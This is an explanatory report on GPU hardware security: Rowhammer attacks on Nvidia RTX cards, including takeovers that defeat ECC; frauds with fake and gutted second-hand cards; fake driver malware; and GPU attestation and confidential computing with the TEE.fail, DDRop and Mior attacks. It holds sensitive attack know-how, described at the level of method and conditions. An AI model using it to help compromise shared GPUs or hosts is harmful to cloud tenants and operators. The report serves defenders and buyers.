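The team could turn on ECC only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in the cloud and the provider did not let customers enable it. The takeover with ECC on was therefore shown only on the A6000, as The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly implies that it worked on all four cards.

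With ECC on, the team recorded 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks of the A6000. Both kinds allowed a takeover, but under different conditions.

After a double error, Nvidia's software stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. However, the programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted data during that time. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in positions suitable for the attack. The researchers used the delay to change the host's record of their program's privileges. The change took less than a millisecond and remained after the GPU crashed. The attack works only with the IOMMU off, and the researchers assumed that an attacker would already know where the host keeps that record.

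The triple error caused no crash because the GPU treated it as a single error that it had repaired. The team could therefore use the slower GPUBreach method to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. This is the most serious result in the paper, but it depends on one error on one card. If the flips counted with ECC off were spread at random, the half gigabyte tested would contain only about 0.03 triple errors on average. Either the researchers were lucky or weak cells cluster more than this calculation assumes. An attacker with a different A6000 might have to search for much longer.

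ECC still slowed the attack. Finding suitable errors without crashing the GPU took about four days, and the final stage then took less than two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack on the same card took just over a minute. The team also assumed that nobody else was using the GPU, which made its memory layout easier to predict. The team has not shown a takeover with ECC on when several customers share a busy card.

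Crashing the GPU is much easier than taking it over. On the A6000, the attack caused about one double error an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, the card would be out of service about 23 percent of the time. The researchers estimate that an A5000 with ECC on would crash every 20 minutes and be out of service nearly half the time.

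After a double error, the GPU also replaces the affected row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and a ninth double error in a bank marks the card as defective and eligible for replacement. The attack got a card marked as defective within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card under warranty, and a malicious tenant could use it to make a cloud company retire a healthy card.

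The team told Nvidia on 29 April 2026 and kept the findings secret until late August at the company's request. According to The Next Web, Nvidia published a new security notice on 21 August. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported on 7 September that the flaw still had no patch and no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious result |
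|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | Off | Not relevant | Another user's model ruined |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 16 of 17 RTX A6000s | Off | Off | Access to all of the host's memory |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off or not available | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | On | Control of the host |
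| GPUThor, double error | RTX A6000 | On | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, triple error | RTX A6000 | On | On | Control of the host |

### Who is exposed

An attacker first has to run a CUDA program on the machine. The most obvious targets are therefore GPUs that several people share, such as those in clouds, universities and companies, where any user could attack the others or the operator. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and all these attacks work best with ECC off.

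A machine with one user is at risk if it runs untrusted code, because a downloaded program that uses the GPU could gain full control of the computer even if it started with only ordinary privileges. None of the five attacks started from a web page. However, researchers have run Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory from a browser, so web pages may eventually be able to attack GPU memory too.

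Consumer cards are a particular concern because most lack ECC, but the RTX 3060 is the only GeForce model on which these studies found bit flips. GPUThor produced none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that the spring attacks also failed on the tested cards that use GDDR7, the memory in the current RTX 50 series.

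GPUThor also caused no bit flips on four data-centre cards: the A10, L4 and L40, which use GDDR memory, and the A30, which uses HBM. The A10's chip is from the same family as that of the vulnerable A6000, so the chip's name is not enough to tell whether a card is at risk. Lin and colleagues suggest that the memory's built-in defence may work differently on the cards without flips.

These negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. The GPUThor team tested only one gigabyte on each of these cards, using patterns it had developed on the A5000. The A6000 looked almost safe in July 2025, with eight flips in four banks, but a year later the GPUThor team found 57,247 in four banks of the same model. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that produced Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, so HBM is not immune in principle. According to Lin and colleagues, Nvidia's 2025 notice suggests that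 the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected.

GPUHammer found no bit flips on the A100, and GPUThor reports no test of it. GPUThor points out that the A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine a double error to the program that caused it, so an attacker could not easily crash everyone else's work. It predicts that their ECC could still miss a triple error, which would allow a takeover, but nobody has yet produced such an error on an A100.

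The code for GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is already public, and the GPUThor team planned to release its own on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. It is unclear whether the release went ahead. Published code would help operators test their own cards, but it would also save an attacker months of work.

### Defences and their costs

Switching on ECC is still worthwhile. It defeats the four earlier attacks, and it turned GPUThor's one-minute takeover of the A6000 into a search lasting days. ECC uses 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes, and slows programs by 3 to 10 percent. With a 10 percent slowdown, a cloud company has to buy about ten GPUs to do the work of nine, which helps to explain why some leave ECC off.

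Enabling the IOMMU adds much less overhead, although checking each transfer can slow some work slightly. It blocks the simplest routes from the GPU to the host, including GPUThor's double-error attack. It cannot protect one customer's data in the GPU's memory from another customer, and GPUBreach shows that it does not always protect the host.

Giving each customer a whole card solves the first of these problems, because the GPU then holds no other customer's data to attack. The added cost depends on how much of the card each customer uses. Two customers who each need 40 percent of a GPU could share one card, but under this policy they need two.

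This does not protect the host if the customer's program runs in a container, because the driver is then part of the operator's system. A virtual machine offers better protection. If the operator assigns the whole GPU to it, the driver runs inside the virtual machine, and an attacker who takes over the driver gains control only of a system they have already rented. The IOMMU must be on to stop the GPU from accessing the rest of the host's memory. GPUThor describes attacks on three cloud cards from inside virtual machines that the researchers controlled, and it does not report an escape from them.

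With ECC on, operators can also watch for attacks by monitoring the GPU's count of corrected errors. An attack that causes hundreds of flips an hour should stand out. Monitoring takes few resources, and an operator could stop a suspicious program during the days it needs to find a useful error. But an alarm has to respond to the first unusual rise. Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. A triple error also looks like a successful correction, so the count can't show when a takeover happens.

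Nvidia could make page tables harder to attack by changing the driver. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping the tables physically apart from programs' data, or placing them unpredictably. Bit flips could still happen, but an attacker would find it harder to use one to take control of the GPU. The separation has to follow the physical arrangement of rows in the memory chips, which does not match the order of their addresses.

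A lasting repair has to be built into the memory itself, so it cannot help the owner of an existing A6000. One proposal is for the chip to count how often each row opens and trigger a pause for extra refreshes when a count gets too high. Unlike the present defence, it would keep track of a row even if a program opened many others. Another is a stronger code that can repair several flips at once. Both would take up space or time, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody has yet measured the overhead of the counting schemes on a GPU. HBM3 and GDDR7 also support error correction inside each memory chip, but researchers have already overcome a similar feature in DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computers.

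## What risks do buyers of consumer and second-hand graphics cards run?

Fraud against buyers is much better documented than tampering or Rowhammer attacks. Between June and September 2026, news sites described buyers in China, Russia and Germany who had paid for cards that could never have worked, or for no card at all. There is no confirmed public case of someone altering a consumer graphics card to spy on its buyer. Most GeForce cards lack ECC, but nobody has publicly reported a Rowhammer attack on a home user.

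This difference exists partly because buyers can notice fraud more easily. A card without a processor produces no picture, while a card built for spying would work normally. Most reports of fraud also begin with a victim's video or forum post, and there are no reliable figures on how many buyers lose money. But fraud takes little skill and makes money immediately, whereas spying through a graphics card would require hardware expertise, and the spy would rarely know who would buy the card.

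### Old cards under new names

A graphics card identifies itself to the computer through firmware stored in a chip on its board. A seller can rewrite this firmware to make an old card appear as a newer model. gHacks' *Latest GPU-Z detects some fake NVIDIA cards* gives the example of a GTS 450, released in 2010, disguised as a GTX 1060, which came out six years later and has at least six times as many cores. Other fakes report more memory than they have, and some do both, according to Notebookcheck.

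In October 2018 TechPowerUp added a check for fake Nvidia cards to GPU-Z, its free program for identifying graphics hardware. GPU-Z puts the word FAKE in front of the card's name if it finds one of 14 old Nvidia chips under a false label. Slashdot's *GPU-Z Can Now Detect Fake NVIDIA Graphics Cards* lists the chips, all of which date from 2012 or earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards*, TechPowerUp said that most of the fakes were on sale in China but some reached Western buyers through eBay.

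Relabelling is harder on newer cards because Nvidia's chips, starting with the GeForce 900 series of 2014, reject start-up firmware that lacks a valid signature. Hobbyists published tools in 2023 that bypassed some of these checks, so this fraud is still possible.

### Cards without a processor

Other sellers remove the valuable parts. Dexter (2026), in *Снаружи — RTX 5090, внутри — пустота*, reported on 8 September that one person had sold RTX 5090 cards to two buyers after unsoldering the processors and memory chips. The German seller made about $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands*. Such a card can look complete from the outside because the cooler hides the empty spaces on the board.

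Some sellers fit cards with imitation chips. In June, *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) described a card with a plastic processor, production dates in 2030 and no working memory. The victim was Brother Zhang, a well-known hardware dealer who told the story on the Chinese video site Bilibili, according to TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026). Since the card fooled a professional, an ordinary buyer looking at photographs has little chance of spotting a similar fake.

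A card sold as broken can also be a fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a card that the buyer had planned to repair. A Russian repair specialist found that it had a realistic fake processor and swapped memory chips. Switching the card on before paying would not have revealed the fraud, because the buyer already expected it to fail.

Parts missing from a graphics card are valuable on their own, so a seller can sell a working processor to a repairer and then sell the rest of the card as if it were whole.

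In the simplest frauds, the buyer receives no card. BottleneckPC's *Used GPU Scams* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 a buyer in Russia paid about $1,125 for an RTX 5070 Ti and found a two-litre bottle of water in the factory-sealed box. He had evidence for his complaint because he had started filming at the collection point before he touched the packaging. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon seller sends $1,400 RTX 5080 customer a cheap "gift"* (2026) described a customer who received a trinket and a message claiming that the card was still on its way. Sending any parcel can make a tracking record show a delivery, and the promise of a second parcel may keep the customer waiting until it is too late to claim a refund. In November, *Here's what to look for so you don't get scammed* (Peachey, 2026) warned about tricks with tracking numbers as well as missing memory.

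### Repaired and enlarged cards

An altered card is not necessarily fraudulent. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), by the hardware review channel Gamers Nexus, reports from Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan on the trade in Nvidia's AI chips. It describes independent repair shops that salvage chips from dead circuit boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's official models.

To move a graphics processor to another board, a repairer heats the original board until the solder melts, lifts off the chip, replaces the tiny balls of solder underneath it and attaches it to the new board. Gamers Nexus met one repairer who considered this routine. A standard RTX 4090 has twelve 2-gigabyte memory chips, or 24 gigabytes. Moving its processor to a board with space for twelve more chips allows 48 gigabytes, so the card can run AI models that would not fit on the original.

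Gamers Nexus does not count these shops as part of the black market, although they sometimes work on export-controlled GPUs. It also interviewed a buyer in the United States who removed the processors from cards and sent them to Chinese companies, in breach of export law. This confirms that there is demand for loose processors, but nobody has publicly traced the processors missing from the German cards.

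A shop can honestly sell a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 as an unofficial, rebuilt card, but the card is counterfeit if the shop sells it as a new, official model.

Rebuilding a card normally ends the original maker's warranty, so the buyer has to rely on the repair shop's promise. Someone who buys a counterfeit has no valid warranty from the supposed maker and must recover the money from the seller or the marketplace. Nvidia has reportedly worked with Chinese online shops, including JD.com and Douyin, to remove counterfeit GeForce cards from sale (T0@st, *NVIDIA Ramps Up Battle Against Makers of Unlicensed GeForce Cards*). This may prevent later sales but does not compensate people who have already bought one.

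Driver and firmware updates can also cause trouble. Nvidia's normal driver may work on a rebuilt card, but Nvidia has no obligation to keep it working. Installing a board partner's firmware update is riskier, because the partner wrote it for a different board with different memory. If a card has been relabelled, the driver for the model on the box does not suit the chip inside. Nvidia stopped fixing driver flaws for the GTS 450's generation years ago, so owners of that card remain exposed to any flaws found since.

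A card with expanded memory needs firmware that recognises the extra capacity, and the buyer should ask where that firmware came from. Recent chips check the firmware's signature, which offers some protection whether or not the seller is honest. But a valid signature doesn't show that the memory is sound or that nobody has added a part to the board, because it covers only the firmware.

### Motherboards that left memory open

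A part added to a card could try to read the host's memory by DMA, which the IOMMU should prevent. In December 2025 researchers disclosed that some motherboards did not switch on the IOMMU early enough in start-up, even though their firmware reported that it was active. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) explains that a malicious PCIe device could read or change memory before the operating system loaded its own defences.

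Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games found the flaw while working to stop cheating. Some players cheat by installing a card that reads a game's data directly from memory, bypassing the CPU and Windows. Because code that loads first can interfere with everything that loads later, such a device could insert code in the first seconds after power-on and hide it from Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat program.

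The motherboard makers ASRock, Asus, Gigabyte and MSI confirmed that the flaw affected some of their boards. Asus listed 13 Intel chipsets, the supporting chips that define a family of motherboards. GIGABYTE's *Vulnerability in UEFI Firmware Modules Prevents IOMMU Initialization on Certain Motherboards* (2025) covers boards for both Intel and AMD processors and rates the flaw 6.8 out of 10, which is medium severity. Supermicro, which makes server boards, told CERT/CC that the flaw did not affect its firmware. Dell, HP and Lenovo had not provided a statement.

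A firmware update from the motherboard's maker fixes the flaw. Asus also tells owners to set "IOMMU DMA Protection" to full protection in the start-up settings and to avoid unknown add-on devices without security certification. Most of Gigabyte's updates were ready when the flaw became public, four months after CERT/CC notified the makers. Riot prevented some players from starting its game *Valorant* until they updated their firmware.

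An attacker cannot exploit the flaw over the internet alone, because someone has to attach a malicious device to the computer. A buyer who installed a tampered second-hand card would do this for the seller. Such a card is possible in principle, but its maker would have to hide extra hardware on it and make that hardware do something useful to an attacker in a stranger's computer. Nobody has reported such a card, and Riot presents cheating as the practical danger.

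### Fake drivers and test programs

Criminals can reach many more home users with fake software than with altered hardware. A graphics card needs a driver, and people usually let its installer make any change to the computer.

*Lazarus' latest tactics*, by Bardaș, traces one attack that began with a mock job interview. A web page reported a camera fault and offered the applicant a repair command that appeared to use an Nvidia address. When the applicant copied the command, the page substituted a malicious one. The malicious command displayed a convincing driver update while stealing passwords and cryptocurrency data and installing a remote-control program. Bardaș attributes the attack to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, because of similarities in its code and methods. Sophos' *NICKEL ALLEY strategy* describes attacks in late 2025 that also used Nvidia's name to disguise malware.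 The targets were mostly technology workers, so these campaigns were not specifically about graphics cards.

Other criminals have targeted people searching for graphics drivers. Tech Monitor reported that Google adverts led to imitation Nvidia sites containing AuroraStealer, a program that steals information. PC Gamer's *Google serves up fake AMD driver downloads in search results* confirmed that an imitation AMD site also existed but did not analyse the file it offered.

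Buyers who download software to test a second-hand card can infect their computers with malware. In May 2026 Microsoft described fake copies of FurMark, which puts a graphics card under heavy load, and HWMonitor, which shows its temperature. The downloads installed software that used the victim's GPU to mine cryptocurrency, according to Tom's Hardware. VPNCentral's *Fake utility downloads install ScreenConnect and GPU miners on Windows PCs* adds that they also installed a remote-control program. Search results led victims to the files, and in some cases an AI chatbot recommended them.

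In September, Microsoft (2026) described another campaign that used fake download pages, including one for driver software from Razer, a maker of gaming equipment. The site changed the file's contents with each download, so a list of known malicious files would have missed new copies. The malware also tried to disable Windows updates. Its victims were mainly Chinese-speaking users and the Chinese operations of multinational organisations.

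Downloading from the maker's own site avoids most of these traps. However, TechRadar's *Geekom reveals multiple mini-PCs may be infected with malware* reported in August 2026 that Geekom, a maker of small computers, had found malware in a network driver on an old page of its site. A valid signature is also useful evidence that a driver is genuine, but criminals have signed malware with Nvidia certificates stolen in 2022.

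### Home and data-centre protections

Current GeForce cards and data-centre GPUs both check that their firmware is signed. They differ mainly in what the owner can verify and who does the verifying.

| Protection | Home computer | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Signed GPU firmware | Yes, on current cards | Yes |
| Remote attestation of the GPU | Usually unavailable | Available on recent models, if the operator uses it |
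| Installing updates | The owner has to remember | Staff can manage the whole fleet |
| Watching for intruders | Mostly antivirus software | Staff can monitor logs and management networks |
| Inspection on delivery | Whatever the buyer can see or test | Staff can compare parts and firmware with the order |

Home users avoid some of the risks that data centres face, because most home computers have no baseboard management controller (BMC) for an intruder to attack and strangers do not rent time on the GPU. These differences do little to prevent fraud, since a dishonest seller can profit from any buyer.

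### What a buyer can check

The most useful test is to watch the card run in a computer before paying. A demanding game or stress test should show whether it overheats, and its speed should be close to published results for the same model. A memory test should write data across the card's full advertised capacity and read it back, because a card sold as having 24 gigabytes but containing only 8 may run a small program normally and fail only when the test needs more.

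Online buyers usually have to pay for a card before they can test whether it is fake. PC Gamer's *GPU-Z will now tell you if the Nvidia graphics card you bought* points out that software can identify a fake only once the buyer has the card. A payment method with a reliable refund process is therefore as important as the test.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the parcel and unboxing | An empty box or the wrong product, with evidence for a refund | A faulty or altered card that looks right |
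| Asking the maker about the serial number | An invalid number or expired warranty | A genuine number copied onto a fake |
| Running GPU-Z | Certain old chips under false names | Newer chips it does not check for, and changes to the board |
| Stress and memory tests | Poor speed, overheating or missing memory | A hidden part, or a repair that will fail later |
| Removing the cooler | Missing or crudely imitated chips | A convincing imitation or a change inside a chip |
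| Checking a driver's source and signature | Most imitation downloads | Malware on the maker's site or signed with a stolen certificate |

GPU-Z can also give false alarms. It once flagged a genuine card because Nvidia had used an unexpected chip in that model, and the program's developer promised a correction. Removing the cooler can damage the card or complicate a warranty claim.

None of these checks can rule out a carefully hidden part in a card that otherwise works. Buying a new card from a large shop reduces that risk, because an attacker targeting one person cannot easily predict which card that person will receive.

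## How does a GPU prove that it is genuine and unmodified?

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can identify themselves through a process called attestation. Each contains a secret key from the factory and can sign a report of the firmware it is running. A customer can check the signature remotely and compare the report with values that Nvidia publishes. This is more reliable than checking the serial number, which a seller can copy, or the name a card displays, which rewritten firmware can falsify. Attestation matters most to people who rent GPUs, because they never see the hardware.

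### One attestation, step by step

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how an H100 proves that it is genuine and unmodified. Nvidia keeps much of the firmware secret, so the researchers intercepted messages between the driver and the chip and compared them with Nvidia's patents.

Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patients' records on a rented H100. The hospital's software runs in a virtual machine on the cloud company's server, along with a program called the verifier. The verifier has to establish that the GPU is genuine and unmodified before the records go to it.

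At the factory, Nvidia burns a different secret key into the fuses of each chip. A manufacturer can set these fuses only once. Software on the host cannot read the key, because only a security processor inside the GPU has access to it. A counterfeiter who buys one genuine H100 therefore cannot simply copy its identity onto other cards.

Nvidia also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so a forger can't invent a key and pass it off as Nvidia's. This certificate belongs to a chain of five that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. The driver supplies three of the five, including a copy of the root, but the verifier uses its own copy of the root because a malicious driver could supply a false one. The verifier also checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, as it might after a key leaked.

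When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash of each piece. It combines the fused secret with some of these measurements to make a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key, so an altered version cannot sign reports with the original's key.

The verifier now sends a random number, or nonce, which the GPU has to include in its report. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record a good report, install altered firmware and replay the recording. The nonce has 256 bits, or about 10 to the power of 77 possible values, so an operator with a billion recorded reports has practically no chance of holding one with the right nonce. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a mismatched nonce among the errors that make attestation fail.

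The GPU replies with a report containing 64 measurements and the version numbers of its driver and start-up firmware, all signed with the attestation key. The report passes through a host that the hospital does not trust, but the signature would reveal any change made on the way.

Even when the signature is valid, the verifier needs reference values, or "golden" measurements, to judge whether the GPU's measurements are good. Nvidia generates these values with each version of its driver and firmware, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service that distributes them. The verifier fetches the values for the versions in the report, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the GPU's measurements. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* says that customers can run this comparison themselves or leave it to Nvidia's cloud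 service, and that Nvidia can revoke the certificate for a set of reference values it no longer trusts.

The last step is to decide whether to unlock the hospital's records. The hospital keeps them encrypted and leaves the decryption key with a separate service, which releases the key only if the results satisfy the hospital's policy. The policy might require a recent firmware version, because an old version with a known flaw could still match its own reference values. If the check fails, the operator has only encrypted records. If it succeeds, the hospital's software switches the GPU to a "ready" state and starts work.

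The hospital also has to check the CPU, because the verifier runs on it. In the arrangement Intel describes, Intel's service checks the CPU and the protected virtual machine, and Nvidia's service checks the GPU separately.

### Two standards: SPDM and DICE

Part of Nvidia's process uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF. SPDM defines the messages that components use to request each other's certificates and measurements and to agree on encryption keys. Software that uses SPDM can query devices from different makers in the same way.

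The Trusted Computing Group, another industry body, developed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which defines how a device derives its keys from a built-in secret and its firmware. The first stage of start-up combines the secret with a hash of the next piece of firmware and passes only the result to that piece, which does the same for the one after it. An attacker who changes an early piece therefore changes every later secret and cannot work backwards to the original secret.

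The other devices in a GPU server need checking too. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that the company has built SPDM attestation into its ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network adapters, its BlueField-3 DPU and its NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs. BlueField-3 also supports DICE and creates new certificates each time it starts. An operator can therefore check these devices as well as the GPUs, but somebody has to set up the check for each one.

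Cloud companies have adopted GPU attestation. Alibaba Cloud describes a service that uses SPDM to encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU and lets the customer request an attestation report. Microsoft and Google also rent out protected virtual machines with H100s.

### Caliptra, an open root of trust

All these checks start from a root of trust whose design the maker usually keeps secret. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to provide an open alternative. It is a circuit block with its own firmware, which any company can build into a CPU, GPU or storage device. The block measures the device's firmware, holds the device's identity and signs its reports.

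*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, puts the complete block at 1,640,145 logic gates, 62 percent of which handle cryptography and keys. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01 percent of an H100's total. The block's memory would add to this figure, but size is no reason to leave the block out of a GPU. Independent companies verify each release mathematically, and the project publishes the test results along with the design. Version 2.1 also includes signatures meant to resist quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures commonly used now.

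It is harder to find out which chips contain the block. In *Caliptra*, written after the 2022 launch, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud companies are increasingly embedding it, but gives no count. Nvidia and AMD help steer the project, but not all their GPUs necessarily use it. The H100 relies on Nvidia's own security processors. AMD says its GPUs have a root of trust in silicon and that outside reviewers test its hardware and firmware.

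Publishing a design openly lets researchers look for mistakes and hidden functions in it. This cannot show that a foundry manufactured the design faithfully, so a customer would still need another defence against hardware trojans.

### How confidential computing uses attestation

A cloud company normally controls the hypervisor, the software that runs its customers' virtual machines, and can use it to read their memory. Confidential computing technologies such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor does not have. Attestation is essential to both, because a customer who cannot check the machine might send secrets to an ordinary one that is falsely presented as protected.

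NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. The protection also requires a CPU with TDX or SEV-SNP, and the driver has to run inside the protected virtual machine. AMD said in March 2025 that its Instinct GPUs were "advancing" confidential computing, but did not name a model that supported it.

On the H100 that Gu and colleagues examined, the driver and the GPU use SPDM to agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. Data travels to the GPU encrypted, through a shared area of the host's memory and across PCIe, and the GPU decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Each message also has a counter, so if an attacker resends an old message, it fails the check.

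A firewall stops the host from reading the protected region or most of the GPU's control registers. The researchers read every register address with the protection off and then on. The share of addresses that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent, which is 1,042 addresses. Nvidia has not said what those registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they have to stay accessible.

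Data in the GPU's memory is unencrypted, but HBM's sealed package makes it harder to insert a device between the processor and its memory than it is on a CPU's motherboard. Nvidia does not claim to protect against attacks that open the package. It also does not guarantee that the service will stay available, since an operator can always cut the power.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying information readable. A malicious host can follow the progress of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. The time a large transfer takes could also reveal its size. These leaks do not let the host read a patient's record, but the researchers could not assess the route that CUDA programs use because its software is closed-source. They reported all the findings to Nvidia.

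Connections between GPUs were a larger gap, because Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode, which let several Hopper GPUs work together, did not encrypt traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast GPU-to-GPU connection. In a reply on its forum (*Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*), Nvidia confirmed that this traffic was exposed to physical attack but thought the equipment to read it would be hard to obtain. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic.

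### The cost in speed

In published tests, confidential computing reduced a GPU's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two language models on a single H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai.

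| Hardware and work | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | Responses about 21% slower |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Responses about 27–30% slower |
| One B200, standard software | 34–39% less output |
| One B200, corrected software | Under 1% less output |
| Four or eight B200s answering questions, well configured | About 1.5–3% less output |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10–13% less output |

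On a single GPU, most of the slowdown comes from the protected command channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to every command the CPU sends. Encryption itself accounts for little of it. In one test, a language model needed about 185 commands for each step of its answer, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.51 and made the model run about a third slower. Software that bundles the commands together avoids most of this delay. Other software no longer prepared the next step while the GPU worked on the current one, and Asad and Grunseid removed the resulting delay with a patch.

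When several GPUs work together, they have to encrypt the data they send one another, which adds overhead that software cannot remove. Training involves a lot of this traffic.

With good configuration, an operator who loses 3 percent of performance needs about 103 GPUs to do the work of 100. Bad configuration can raise the loss to 35 percent and the number of GPUs to about 154, which gives the operator a strong reason to leave the protection off. The H100 and B200 results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the newer chip, because the two studies used different models, software and measures of speed.

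### TEE.fail

In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with brief access to a server could undermine this whole arrangement using equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker watch the encrypted traffic between a CPU and its DDR5 memory. The researchers built it from second-hand parts with a soldering iron and tweezers. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, as a dishonest operator would have.

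The CPUs always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer who cannot decrypt a value can still recognise it when it reappears in the traffic. By watching for repeats while the CPU signed something, the researchers worked out a secret Intel key used in attestation. The computer had Intel's highest trust rating.

With that key, they could sign a report describing any software they liked. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received the top rating.

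Breaking the CPU's protection also let the researchers defeat the GPU's checks, although they did not extract any Nvidia key. An Nvidia report does not identify the virtual machine that is using the GPU, so an attacker can pass the customer's challenge to a genuine GPU in another computer and return its answer. The nonce does not prevent this, because the genuine GPU produces a fresh answer. The protected virtual machine would normally prevent such a swap, but an attacker who has broken the CPU's protection can fake that virtual machine too. The researchers ran AI programs without any protection while the customer's checks showed that Nvidia's confidential computing was active.

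Intel, AMD and Nvidia offered no fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the product's protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia told the journalist Dan Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but the attack defeats TDX, so only the physical controls would help.

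Intel defends its position by saying that full protection against physical attacks would add significantly to the cost of running servers, which need to protect up to a terabyte of memory or more. Its early protected memory used stronger encryption but covered only a few hundred megabytes. Intel cannot change the encryption in existing CPUs with an update.

Critics reply that customers buy confidential computing to avoid having to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machines. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, found more than a dozen organisations whose public claims about the protection were confusing, misleading or false. The criticism is fair for networks that let anyone join with a machine at home, as some blockchain services did. It is weaker for a large cloud company with guarded buildings, where confidential computing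 still hinders a remote intruder or a rogue administrator without access to the racks. After TEE.fail, some services began to check where a machine is located or to accept only CPUs on an approved list.

### Cheaper hardware and a software attack

In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed the next device, a $159 board that makes the memory silently ignore some of the CPU's writes. The CPU later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, so it cannot tell that the data is out of date. The counters on the H100's encrypted link prevent a similar attack there, but the memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP has no equivalent.

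On Intel's CPUs, the attack lets a malicious virtual machine replace its own measurements with those of a trusted one. Intel's genuine key then signs the false report. This is harder to deal with than a stolen key, which Intel could revoke. DDRop also runs at the memory's full speed, while the earlier device had to slow the memory down, which an alert customer might notice. The attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to fit the board and can do the rest through software. The researchers point out that someone could also plant the board during shipping.

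Software alone can also defeat AMD's protection. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can misdirect the messages of AMD's security processor while the processor is setting up the protection. The processor's checks pass, but important defences never start. The hypervisor can then read or change a customer's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. AMD cannot dismiss this as a physical attack, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from the hypervisor.

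AMD has sometimes defended against attacks outside its stated limits. In December 2025 it released firmware for several generations of server CPU against a different physical attack, which could have let an intruder run code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the update an additional layer of defence and maintains that the attack was out of scope.

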